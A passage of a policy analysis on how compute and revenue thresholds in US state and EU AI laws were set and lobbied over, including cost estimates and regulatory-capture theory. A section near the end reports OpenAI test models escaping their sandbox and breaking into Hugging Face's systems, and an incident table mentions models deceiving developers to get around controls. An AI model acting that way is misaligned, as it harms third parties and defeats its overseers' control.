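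Rinehart (2025) recounts in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that three trade associations told the bureau this estimate was far too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a crypto payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At $100 an hour, the wage that California's economists assumed for a lawyer, 333 hours would cost about $33,000, so Pundi X's estimate is about 20 times higher. Neither estimate is strong evidence, because Pundi X does not train frontier models and federal auditors have found that agencies often base such hour counts on an analyst's personal judgement.

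Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used language models instead. *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports their estimates of the hours a frontier company would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act, which still required outside audits. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At the same lawyer's wage, the first year would cost about $110,000 to $280,000. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign of how uncertain the costs were, but it may only show that language models are poor at this task.

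*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. That estimate covers AI systems in general, most of which cost far less to build than a frontier model, so it is weak evidence of compliance costs for companies near a compute threshold.

All these estimates predate the American state laws. They suggest a cost of several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year for a developer with a few large models. Writing a safety framework, setting up a channel for whistleblowers and learning the law cost about the same for any company. Evaluations cost more as a company releases more models, and security costs more as its infrastructure grows.

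Two further costs, delay and fines, depend on how the law is written. Delay costs a successful company more, because millions of customers may be waiting for a release that is postponed by three months. Fines can weigh more heavily on smaller companies. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company with $1 billion and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set fines as a percentage of computing cost, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so they would have grown with the model.

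### An invented example with three companies

Suppose complying with an AI law costs a company $5 million a year, whatever its size. This is more than most of the estimates above, but it allows for several models a year and an annual audit. The three companies below are invented.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Largest training run (FLOP) | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 2 × 10^27 | 0.025% |
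| Middle | $1 billion | 3 × 10^26 | 0.5% |
| Small | $50 million | 3 × 10^25 | 10% |

The next table shows which of them the law covers. For simplicity, the table counts companies below the revenue floor as fully exempt, although the state laws still impose lighter duties on them.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Covered without a revenue floor | Covered with a $500 million floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Large, middle, small | Large, middle |
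| 10^26 | Large, middle | Large, middle |
| 10^27 | Large | Large |

Assume that each company wants above all to avoid the cost, and otherwise prefers its rivals to bear it. Without a floor, the small company likes 10^26 best, because the law then covers both of its rivals but not the small company itself. It likes 10^27 less, because that threshold also exempts the middle company. The middle company likes 10^27 best. Failing that, it prefers 10^25 to 10^26, because it has to comply either way and at 10^25 the small company does too. The large company would rather have no law, but if there has to be one, it wants the threshold at 10^25.

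In general, a company wants the threshold just above its own largest model. If it cannot avoid being covered, it wants the threshold as low as possible. So a company that has always argued for a higher threshold may reverse its position soon after it starts training bigger models, without changing its view of the risks.

With the revenue floor, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 makes no difference to any of the three companies. The law covers the large and middle ones at both thresholds, and the small one at neither.

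Companies also consider their future training runs. If the small company's runs grow 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI projected for the largest runs, it will pass 10^26 in about nine months. Raising the threshold tenfold would delay coverage by about eighteen months, saving the company $7.5 million at $5 million a year. That is significant for a company with $50 million in revenue, but small compared with what it will be spending on chips by then.

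*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden should be light because any company able to pay for this much compute can also afford to comply. It expects compliance to be a small fraction of development costs, and wants the threshold to rise so that it keeps covering only a few systems. In the example, the burden is light for the large company. But the small company may have raised tens of millions of dollars to train its model, and $5 million a year would be a noticeable part of that.

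### Why companies seek or support regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry could ask the government for money, but newcomers would then claim a share. A rule that keeps newcomers out protects the companies already there. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

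A compute threshold is a much weaker barrier than an airline licence, because any company may train a smaller model without these duties, or a larger one if it accepts them. It is closer to the policies Stigler described that slow the growth of new firms, since a company takes on the cost of compliance when its models reach a certain size.

Stigler's main statistical test also concerned a numerical limit. Around 1930, trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads, and every state restricted their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed only 7,000 pounds of cargo on a truck that served two or more railroad stations and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads mostly hauled freight too far for trucks to compete, and where the roads were better. These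 factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Good roads are also a legitimate reason to allow heavier trucks, so the test suggests that commercial interests influenced the limits, but not that they were the only influence.

Stigler argues that large companies do not get everything they want from regulation, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market and regulators often favour them. When the government first set quotas for oil imports, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Revenue floors in AI laws fit this pattern because they favour smaller companies.

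Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why producers tend to win against the public, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Lobbying takes money and effort, but everyone on the same side benefits if it succeeds, so each member of a large group is tempted to leave the work to others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake can organise more easily. The dozen or so developers near the two main thresholds are such a group, unlike ordinary users or the founders of future companies.

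These theories explain why an industry might want rules against outsiders. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed how one company can gain from a rule that also applies to itself. When rivals' costs go up, they produce less, and the market price rises. The leading company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike in a price war, it does not have to sell at a loss or drive anyone out of business. One of the paper's examples was a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leader.

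Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC × (s × e_s) / (s × e_s + e_d)

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of serving one more unit of demand), and s is their market share. The elasticities e_s and e_d measure how strongly the rivals' supply and the customers' demand respond to price. If e_s is 2 and e_d is 1, each dollar added to the rivals' marginal cost raises the price by 29 cents when they have 20% of the market, but by only about 4 cents when they have 2%. A dominant firm therefore gains little from burdening rivals that small.

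There are two reasons to doubt that this is a strong motive for lowering a compute threshold. First, most compliance costs are fixed, so they do not change what it costs to serve another customer. A fixed cost affects the price only if it drives some rivals out of the market or discourages others from entering, as Salop and Scheffman recognised. Second, in the invented example, the burden is heavy only for the small company, and the large company would gain only 0.25% in revenue even if it took all the small one's customers. The middle company has twenty times the small one's sales, but a cost of 0.5% of revenue will not drive it out. The motive makes more sense if the large company fears that the small one might grow into a serious competitor.

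A company can also have a respectable reason to want its rivals covered. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, describes it in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. If one company tests its model for six months while a competitor tests for three and launches first, the careful company loses customers and tests for only three months next time. A common rule would remove the disadvantage of being careful, but only if the threshold is low enough to cover the competitor. A company that worries about safety and one that wants to burden its rivals might therefore ask for the same threshold.

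The economist Bruce Yandle described how such motives combine in politics. In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists made the public case for the law that both groups wanted and got. In AI policy, safety campaigners could be the Baptists, and the bootleggers could be companies already above the threshold, or auditors, who gain customers when a lower threshold covers more developers. The safety argument isn't wrong just because some supporters of a threshold profit from it. To judge the threshold, a legislature still has to know whether models just above it are dangerous.

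Many economists now hold a milder view than Stigler's. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022), Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, pointed out that rules with real benefits can still harm competition. Safety testing for new drugs is worthwhile, but large drug companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Likewise, a threshold of 10^25 could be good policy and still favour the largest developers.

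### When company size is a poor guide

Several facts complicate the resulting prediction that large companies will lobby for a low threshold and small ones for a high one.

The large company's first choice in the example was to have no law at all. The response to the BIS proposal fits this. The rule applied only to well-resourced companies, and the trade associations that called its burden too heavy have large technology companies as members. Complaining about paperwork is not the same as opposing a rule, but companies eager to be regulated would be unlikely to do it. The industry was split when California passed SB 53, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A large company may start to support a low threshold only when it expects a law to pass anyway, or when a federal law would replace several state laws that it likes even less.

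Even a large company can want a high threshold if its methods are efficient. Suppose the middle company in the example develops methods four times as good as the large company's. It could match the large company's best model with 5 × 10^26 operations instead of 2 × 10^27. At a threshold of 10^27, it would sell an equally capable product without any of the duties. It would resist both a lower threshold and a change to effective compute, while the large company would have reason to favour both. Real developers may be in a similar position. Epoch AI thought that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations, almost exactly the range between the European and American thresholds. Such a company may also keep a training run slightly below the threshold, as firms in other industries stay just under size limits.

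Revenue floors further weaken the link between the threshold and company size. With a floor of $500 million, a start-up has much less reason to care whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. But a floor meant to protect small companies also exempts some rich ones. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue would be below the floor, even if it was training one of the largest models in the world. A profitable company of moderate size could be above the floor with a fairly ordinary model.

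Venture investors own shares in companies that may train large models years before earning much revenue, so a revenue floor protects their investments for longer than a higher compute threshold would. This helps explain why *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), written on behalf of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues for replacing compute thresholds with revenue ones. Investors also partly solve Olson's problem for start-ups. Hundreds of small companies might never organise, but a single investor with a stake in many of them has enough to gain to pay for the lobbying itself.

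Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, were both between 10^25 and 10^26 on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025. Both companies earn far too much for a revenue floor to exempt them, so the compute threshold decides whether such models bring extra duties. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, objected that the RAISE Act would give an advantage to foreign developers outside its scope. This objection is weaker for a law that, like the EU's, also covers foreign companies selling in its territory.

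Cloud providers may face duties for the machines as well as for the models. The proposed BIS rule also required reports from anyone who owned a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between its machines. At full speed, a cluster at that limit would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Owners of clusters above the limit would have to report them even if every customer trained only small models, so changing the threshold for training compute would not remove this duty. It could still affect cloud providers, because their customers might buy less computation to stay below the threshold.

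Some companies have several of these interests. Google trains frontier models, rents out computers, designs its own chips and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services and train their own models, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. A lower threshold might burden one part of such a company and help another, so size alone does not show which threshold it prefers.

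The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, calls the burden on developers of relatively harmless models a "compliance tax", which is a fair description of a threshold set too low. But the article also warns that a threshold set too high can leave dangerous models outside the law. The public bears that risk, and Olson's theory suggests it will be the least organised group in the debate.

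## How has lobbying changed the thresholds in American state laws?

The main American state bills have used the same compute threshold, 10^26 operations, since February 2024. Companies and their trade associations have influenced the conditions attached to that number much more than the number itself. These conditions include how much a developer must spend or earn before the law applies in full, which of its models count, who can revise the definitions, and which accidents it must report.

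Laws of this kind are rare. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, followed 1,102 AI bills in the 2025 sessions and classed only about a dozen, in nine states, as AI safety bills. California's bills were the most influential, because New York and Illinois later copied the state's definitions.

### SB 1047 and the price of computing

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order. The first version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause would have worked much like a threshold written in effective compute, and developers likewise could not have been sure before training whether it applied.

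The later text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), has no such clause. A model instead had to pass two tests. Its training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and those operations had to cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. If p is the price of one operation, then

smallest training run covered = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million / p).

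The two tests coincide when 10^18 operations cost $1. If the price fell to 25 cents, a developer could use 4 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. The cost test therefore meant that an otherwise fixed threshold would rise as computing became cheaper. The $100 million would also have risen with inflation.

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold by regulation, but not the $100 million cost threshold, so lowering the compute threshold would have had almost no effect. Cutting it to 10^25 operations, for example, would have added only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. At a dollar or less per 10^18 operations, no model would meet both conditions, because even 10^26 operations would cost at most $100 million.

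The bill treated fine-tuning separately. A company that adapted another developer's covered model became responsible for a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations for all of Llama 3.1's training. These limits protected start-ups that build on open models, but they did less for the companies that release those models. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over some versions that others had modified, which is difficult once anyone can download the model.

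Developers and investors mostly argued about other parts of the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments, chiefly to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted many of them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI wrote in August that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier safety. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the registered opponents. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to a 2026 Mission Local article.

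Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he objected to regulating models by size. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill put strict duties on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The first objection is an argument for covering more models and the second for covering fewer, but neither implies a different threshold. Newsom wanted a law that took account of how people use a system and rested on evidence about what models can do.

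### SB 53, July to September 2025

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of academics and policy experts to advise on a replacement, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. Like Heim and Koessler, the group thought training compute might work best as a first filter. It was more sceptical of tests based on the company, writing that "generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable", because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model. Such a test can also catch a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

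Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out these recommendations. The Assembly committee analysed it in July 2025 and again in September, and the two analyses show how the bill changed in between.

The 8 July version of SB 53 defined a "large developer" as any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The committee then persuaded Wiener to add the bill's first revenue floor, $100 million, to spare smaller start-ups. It presented the floor as a response to the expert group's doubts about compute, although the same experts had advised against such tests. The committee took the figure from a proposal for transparency rules published that month by Anthropic, a frontier developer whose own revenue was above the floor.

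In July the committee also made the bill stricter. It added outside audits from 2030, and it lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that defined a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Most of the changes in September went the other way. The committee listed them as narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns", and four of them affected the law's scope:

- The revenue floor for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
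- Models below 10^26 dropped out of the bill, even when their developer had a larger model.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and the legislature got yearly advice from the Department of Technology instead.
- Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

Wiener also gave up the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

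The September text raised the revenue floor but also created a lighter tier of duties below it, so the change did not simply loosen the law. The table shows how the bill would have applied to three hypothetical companies, each with a model above 10^26.

| Yearly revenue | Bill of 8 July | After the July amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | No duties | Light duties |
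| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties |
| $1 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The company with $300 million gained most from the September deal. The smallest company did worse than under the July amendments, which would have exempted it. The largest stayed in the top tier, where the duties had become lighter.

The second change made the compute threshold more important. In the July version, the threshold only determined which companies were covered, and a covered company's duties extended to its smaller models unless it explained why they posed no serious risk. Under the enacted law, the duties apply to a model only if that model itself exceeds 10^26. A developer that relies on reasoning training or distillation may therefore release a very capable model without taking on those duties.

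The trade associations had asked for the third change directly. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide whom the law covered. It considered this a decision for the legislature and doubted that the office had the expertise. The constitutional point is reasonable, but the power was narrower than the coalition implied. The July text let the Attorney General cover only "well-resourced large developers at the frontier" and required new legislation before the law could cover anyone else, so small companies had little to fear. Removing the power mainly deprived the state of a quick way to keep up with the largest developers as their methods changed.

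The revenue floor is harder to attribute to the coalition, because its letters objected to having any floor and never asked for a higher one. In September, it wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size" and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. Large technology companies belong to these associations, and as in the invented example in the previous section, a large company that cannot escape a law would like its smaller rivals to be covered too. But the coalition's position would have narrowed the law as well as widened it, because it also wanted harmless large models left out. In a heading in its July letter, the coalition warned legislators about "competing viewpoints in industry" and "granting competitive advantages", so the associations evidently knew that their own members wanted different things.

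Anthropic supported the September version. It wrote in its letter that the law would formalise what Anthropic and other leading laboratories already did, and would create "a level playing field" by stopping competitors from cutting back on safety. A company that already publishes a safety framework can comply with a law requiring one at little cost, so the letter is consistent with both a sincere concern about safety and an interest in binding rivals. But Anthropic also approved of the exemptions for smaller companies, which suggests that burdening small competitors was not its main aim.

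OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, according to a later account by Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez in Fortune. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's wording supports this but does not show which company obtained which concession. Wiener amended the bill on 5 September, and the committee heard it just six days later. The committee said that some of the groups it listed as supporters or opponents might not have had time to reconsider their positions.

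### The case for using revenue instead

Andreessen Horowitz had set out a more radical proposal in May 2025. Appenzeller and Perault argued that legislators add thresholds to spare start-ups, but that tests based on how a company builds its model do this badly. They reasoned that a start-up may need to train a very large model to compete, so a threshold based on either compute or training cost will put it in the same category as the largest companies.

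Their best argument is that the cost of a model built from other models is hard to define. Suppose one company spends $40 million on pre-training and releases the model, and another spends $10 million on fine-tuning it. It is unclear whether the second company's model cost $10 million or $50 million. Their real example was a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on examples of reasoning from DeepSeek's own larger model. They put the cost of the final training run at under $1,000, the research behind the examples at millions of dollars, and all the related research at Meta and DeepSeek at close to $1 billion. A legislature could justify using any of these figures, and a start-up might be unable to find out what the other companies had spent.

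The same difficulty affects compute, because SB 53 counts later modifications as well as the original training run. The Chamber of Commerce coalition worried about the reverse case, in which the original developer would be held responsible for someone else's changes, and asked for the bill to rule this out.

Appenzeller and Perault also argued that compute thresholds go out of date as computers become faster. They noted that in 2023 the campaign group Pause AI wanted to require government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters, a size that most commercial models exceeded two years later. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more companies over time, but this does not mean that their models are harmless.

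Revenue, by contrast, is a figure accountants already calculate. A company earns it only once customers start buying its product, and by then it can probably afford lawyers and auditors. Appenzeller and Perault accepted that a low floor, such as the $5 million proposed in Colorado, could still catch a young company with high costs. They were more favourable to a Texas proposal of $100 billion and to the $550 billion cut-off in a federal bill on competition among online platforms. A $100 billion floor would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, since neither earned close to that much.

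The main objection is that a developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. A stolen or freely downloadable model, for example, can do harm without earning its developer any money. Newsom's experts made this point using DeepSeek as an example, and the trade associations repeated it. Appenzeller and Perault did not really answer it, because they would prefer the law to regulate the use of AI rather than its development, and that approach doesn't need a threshold that tracks danger. A law about catastrophic risk can sensibly use revenue to decide how much paperwork a company can bear, but revenue is a poor basis for deciding whether anyone should examine its model.

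### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still changing. The act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a spending test, so it applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing for their frontier models. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In New York, the governor can negotiate amendments to a bill after the legislature has passed it. MultiState pointed out in 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul could use this power to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, and she did. The final text keeps the 10^26 compute threshold and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it replaces the spending test with California's revenue floor of $500 million and cuts the maximum fines by 90%.

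The switch from spending to revenue mainly benefits venture-backed developers and their investors. Suppose a company has raised $2 billion, spent $300 million on training and earned $20 million. It would have had all the duties of a large developer under the June version, but has only the lighter ones under the final law. The switch makes no difference to companies like Google or OpenAI, which easily exceed both thresholds. The result is close to what Andreessen Horowitz had recommended a year before, but that doesn't prove that the firm's lobbying caused it, since copying California's law would have produced the same revenue threshold.

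Investors and companies were also spending on elections by then. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and its first backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, the fund chose the bill's author, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. The sum is far larger than the compliance costs in the previous section, which suggests that the donors cared about much more than one state's reporting rules. They may have wanted to discourage other legislators from writing similar bills, and it is less likely that they were trying to secure a particular threshold.

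Illinois kept both numbers when it followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Its legislators changed the duties, however, requiring the outside audits that Wiener had given up in California. Common definitions are convenient for companies because a developer in the top tier in one state is in the top tier in all three. They also make the two numbers harder to change, since any state that changes one alone will be accused of creating a patchwork of laws.

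### A test of the law's scope

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, though the company disclosed it voluntarily. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* drew attention to this gap, and Mission Local reported that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold.

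"Reporting threshold" here means the severity of the harm, not the amount of compute. SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident only if OpenAI was a frontier developer, the incident involved a frontier model, and the harm was of a type that the statute lists. OpenAI met the first condition, because at least one of its earlier models, GPT-4.5, is above 10^26 on Epoch AI's list. Whether it met the second is uncertain, since OpenAI does not publish its training compute. The third was not met, so OpenAI had no duty to report, and a compute threshold of 10^25, or none at all, would not have changed that.

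The definition of a reportable incident was one of the things that changed between July and September 2025.

| Type of incident | Reportable in the July 2025 bill | Reportable in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights | Always | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
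| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Always, except in a test designed to provoke this | Only if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| A catastrophic risk leads to harm | Always | Always |

OpenAI would quite possibly have had to report under the July text. The committee's amendments defined property to include intangible property, so damage to another company's systems or data might have qualified as damage from a loss of control. The July bill also covered all of a large developer's foundation models, so the compute used for any particular model would not have mattered. The trade associations had attacked these definitions as vague, contradictory and too broad. The narrower definition of an incident was the first of the September concessions to matter, although the coalition had devoted much more of its letters to the dispute over revenue and compute.

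Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the same incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, though he warned that future incidents might not be. The EU has both a lower compute threshold and different reporting rules, so the comparison alone doesn't show which of them accounts for the difference. But California's wording excluded the incident whatever the size of the models, so a lower threshold would not have made it reportable there.

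The committee returned to the subject at a hearing in August. Its background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the incident and the law's tests for compute, revenue and harm. It summarised SB 53 as applying to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which leaves out the lighter tier. If the committee that handled the bill can overlook that tier, legislators probably remember the revenue floor better than the rest of the definition.

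### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it proposed to define as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

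The proposal would close little more than the gap that the Hugging Face incident had exposed. A model that damaged another company's systems without exposing anything confidential might still go unreported. OpenAI did not propose a different compute threshold, but its request to cover training relates to a weakness in the existing one. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, a model halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations is not yet a frontier model, even though its developer already counts as a frontier developer. An accident at that stage could therefore fall outside the law.

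*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's view that stricter rules could hinder OpenAI's competitors. That is possible, since monitoring costs money and OpenAI had to improve its own after the incident anyway. But the new duty would apply only to developers of frontier models, and the most important of those are large companies. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI, so they also had reasons to invest in monitoring. The expert's concern would be more convincing if OpenAI had also asked for a lower compute threshold. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI expected tougher rules after such a public failure and wanted to help write them.

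### California's next round

Newsom responded in September with an order for new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the Hugging Face incident (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state can therefore act against a developer even when SB 53 does not require a report, but only if it learns of the incident some other way.

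The order led to a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor's office released on 18 November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), highlights recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. It also calls for power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The incident-reporting recommendation addresses the part of SB 53 that failed in July. None of the highlighted recommendations would raise or lower the 10^26 threshold.

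One of them could make the figure less important, however. The report proposes that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, this would apply some duties below any compute threshold, which would please those who worry about small but dangerous models and alarm the investors who fought for exemptions. California would still need a rule for deciding which companies have the heavier duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, treated the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main design decisions the state still faced. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the study's writing group, had also co-led Newsom's expert group in 2025 and has since moved to Anthropic.

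AB 1, the ASSURE Act, was one of several bills that legislators introduced on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that recorded the concessions of 2025. The Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, which improves the bill's chances of passing. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads AI bills in full, judged in *RTFB* (2026) that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been", and expected it to pass in a similar form after some technical fixes.

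Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, uses compute to decide who is covered, and would also limit the share of a company's computing that can go into AI research and development. It would set a minimum for spending on safety and security, require developers to wait before using a new model for AI research, and allow the state to limit how fast capabilities advance. Companies would then have a reason to lobby over which computing work the state classifies as research, because that work would count toward the limit. Mowshowitz endorsed the bill but expected some very good objections to its main provisions.

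Some large companies have become more willing to accept regulation in principle. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that governments would have to define a safe frontier for AI development in law in 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). He did not commit Microsoft to any particular threshold, and lobbying over SB 53 began in earnest only once the bill's text contained numbers. California's new bills may conflict with the suspension of state laws in the draft Great American AI Act.

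## How was the European Union's threshold fought over?

In the European Union, unlike in the American states, the compute threshold itself changed during the negotiations. The negotiators' draft of the AI Act set it at 10^26 on 28 November 2023 and at 10^25 by 6 December. The change made the law stricter for the largest developers while they and three governments were pressing for weaker rules.

### How compute entered the Act

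The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have regulated how people use AI, with strict duties for uses it considered high-risk. A company that only trained a model would have had few duties beyond cooperating with its customers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how this changed in the Council, where national governments negotiate, and in the European Parliament.

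In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, the Council agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. A developer could avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. In June 2023, the Parliament voted for duties on every "foundation model", its term for much the same technology. Developers would have had to find and reduce risks with the help of independent experts, whatever the size of the model.

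Neither position contained a compute threshold. The idea came up late, in the trilogues, the closed meetings between the three institutions, where negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26. A research paper had used the upper figure as an example that July, and President Biden used it in his order in October. With a threshold, the Parliament could get binding duties for the most powerful models while the Council could spare the rest. After the trilogue of 24 October, the Parliament gave up its plan to cover all foundation models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. Its two lead negotiators then drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for "high-impact" models, as IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reported.

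Google had already argued against thresholds of this kind in an October lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It described two models trained with the same compute, only one of which had been carefully tested. Google argued that a compute threshold would treat them alike even though they would not be equally safe. It added that better algorithms and distillation were making small models surprisingly capable. Google also rejected thresholds based on data or user numbers, and wanted the law to rely on performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

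These are good objections, and independent researchers have made most of them too. But Google acknowledged that the performance tests it preferred were "very nascent", and it wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. That would have left the law with no criterion ready to use and Google with no binding duties as a model developer. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, went further, stating that the concept of a high-impact model "cannot be measured". This fits the earlier prediction that a large company's first choice is no law at all.

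### France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy, the three largest EU countries, agreed on a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). There would be no sanctions at first. The Decoder reported that they opposed exempting small companies because customers might trust smaller European developers less if a code bound only the big ones, which were mostly American. The three governments therefore preferred light rules for all developers to strict rules that applied only to the biggest.

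The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied for this outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, argues that their lobbying was decisive. Mistral had 22 employees, and its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company started. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation when he was France's secretary of state for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models, and the German government adopted the same position.

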